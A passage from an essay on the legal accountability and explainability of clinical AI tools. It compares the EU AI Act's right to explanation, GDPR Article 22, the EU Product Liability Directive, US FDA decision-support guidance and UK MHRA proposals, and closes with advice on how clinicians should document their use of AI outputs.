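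The right also covers fewer patients than some accounts suggest. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) presents the Act as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of medical recommendations, and begins with a radiologist whose software has flagged a lung nodule. But *The Right to Explanation in AI* (Noë, Bouhouita-Guermech and Zawati, 2025) quotes text that limits the right to systems listed in Annex III. If the sepsis patient were in the EU, the triage system would probably be covered. The woman with headaches would probably not have the right, because software that reads brain scans is a medical device under Annex I, even though the decision about her could end in a stroke.

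Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Ankolekar points out that having a clinician make the final decision is supposed to protect the patient, but it usually takes the decision outside Article 22 and so weakens the patient's claim to an explanation. Article 22 may still apply if the clinician merely passes on a score. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Nobody knows whether courts would apply the same reasoning to a ward that acted on every high risk score.

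Noë and colleagues, who study a similar law in Quebec, doubt that rights to explanation can work. They argue that such a right will either burden physicians with explaining what nobody can explain or merely reassure the public, and that "there is no middle ground". Article 86 looks like a middle ground, at least on paper. A triage nurse could tell a patient that software rated her as low risk, that this delayed her review, and which observations the staff considered, all without access to the network's weights. But the critics are right that nobody has defined how much detail makes an explanation meaningful.

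The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers compensation rather than explanation. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a patient can claim from the manufacturer of a defective system without proving negligence. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. They may also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely. A vendor that kept its weighting secret after the sepsis case would therefore risk losing a claim because of that secrecy. The directive answers Ibrahim and Hudson's complaint better than a broader duty of candour would, but it does not apply in England, where their case is set.

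In the United States, whether software is regulated as a medical device can depend on whether clinicians can understand its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision support software is not a device if it lets a professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images cannot use this exemption, so the aneurysm system is a device however well its output is explained. In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration looks for a plain description of the software's logic, the data behind it, the results of testing and any important information missing for the patient. In that revision, the agency also relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

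A developer can meet much of this by describing how the system works in general, which again is closer to interpretability than explainability. Language models raise a harder question, because the trials a chatbot cites may not be what produced its answer, but the doctor can still check whether those trials support the treatment. If the test is meant to ensure that the doctor has independent grounds for the decision, good citations can satisfy it.

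### Ways to share accountability

The MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, set up a national commission on AI in healthcare, which received 761 responses to a call for evidence. *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (HTN, 2026) reports that 73% of responses said the existing framework was not sufficient, and that shared accountability was a prominent theme. The MHRA published the commission's final report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), in September, with a chapter on responsibility across the whole system. The government had not yet responded at the time of publication.

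One way to share accountability is to divide the cost of compensation by contract. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to require manufacturers to carry adequate indemnity cover and to agree in advance how the hospital will recover money after a claim. Hospitals can do this now under existing law, but it works best for large hospitals with good lawyers. It also doesn't protect the clinician's reputation or help the patient find out what happened.

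Ibrahim and Hudson would legally require vendors to supply tools for investigating individual cases, with stricter requirements for systems that could do more harm. This assigns the work to the party that can do it. A clinician would remain answerable for having ignored the patient's confusion, for example, while the vendor would have to account for how the model handled it. But vendors know their tools will produce evidence against them, so an outside body would need to check that the tools give accurate results.

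Lawton and colleagues would have the software give clinicians information instead of recommendations. It would draw attention to the beta-blocker and the confusion, for example, and leave the clinician to weigh them. When a system outputs only "low risk", the clinician has to accept or reject that conclusion and later take the blame for it. The change would match clinicians' responsibility to their control, but it would lose some of the benefit where a system's conclusions are better than the clinician's, as they were for many of the melanoma photographs.

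Documentation supports all of these proposals, because nobody can divide responsibility fairly without knowing what each party did. NHS Resolution recommends recording which version of a tool was in use, how the clinician considered its output, and any reasons for following or overriding it. For chatbots, Clyde & Co would add why the clinician used the tool, what prompt they entered and how they applied the answer to the patient. A radiologist's note about the woman with headaches could be short:

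> "The first reading was normal. Software version 4.2 then marked a 3 mm bulge at a branch. When enlarged, the vessel appears to leave from the side of the bulge, so an aneurysm is more likely than a harmless widening. I recommended an angiogram and discussed a repeat scan with the patient as an alternative."

In the note, the radiologist records what they knew before seeing the software's output and what they checked afterwards. If the angiogram causes a stroke, a committee can judge the decision by that information instead of by the outcome.

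Hospitals can also design documentation rules badly. If the software requires a written reason only when a clinician overrides it, accepting its advice becomes quicker, and the records will make rejections look suspicious while leaving acceptances unexplained. A long form for every alert would waste time, and clinicians would soon fill it with standard phrases. A sensible hospital would ask for a sentence or two whenever an output changed an important decision or the clinician rejected a serious warning. It would also keep its own records of local testing, staff training and the vendor's warnings, so that the detailed evidence after an accident isn't only about the clinician.
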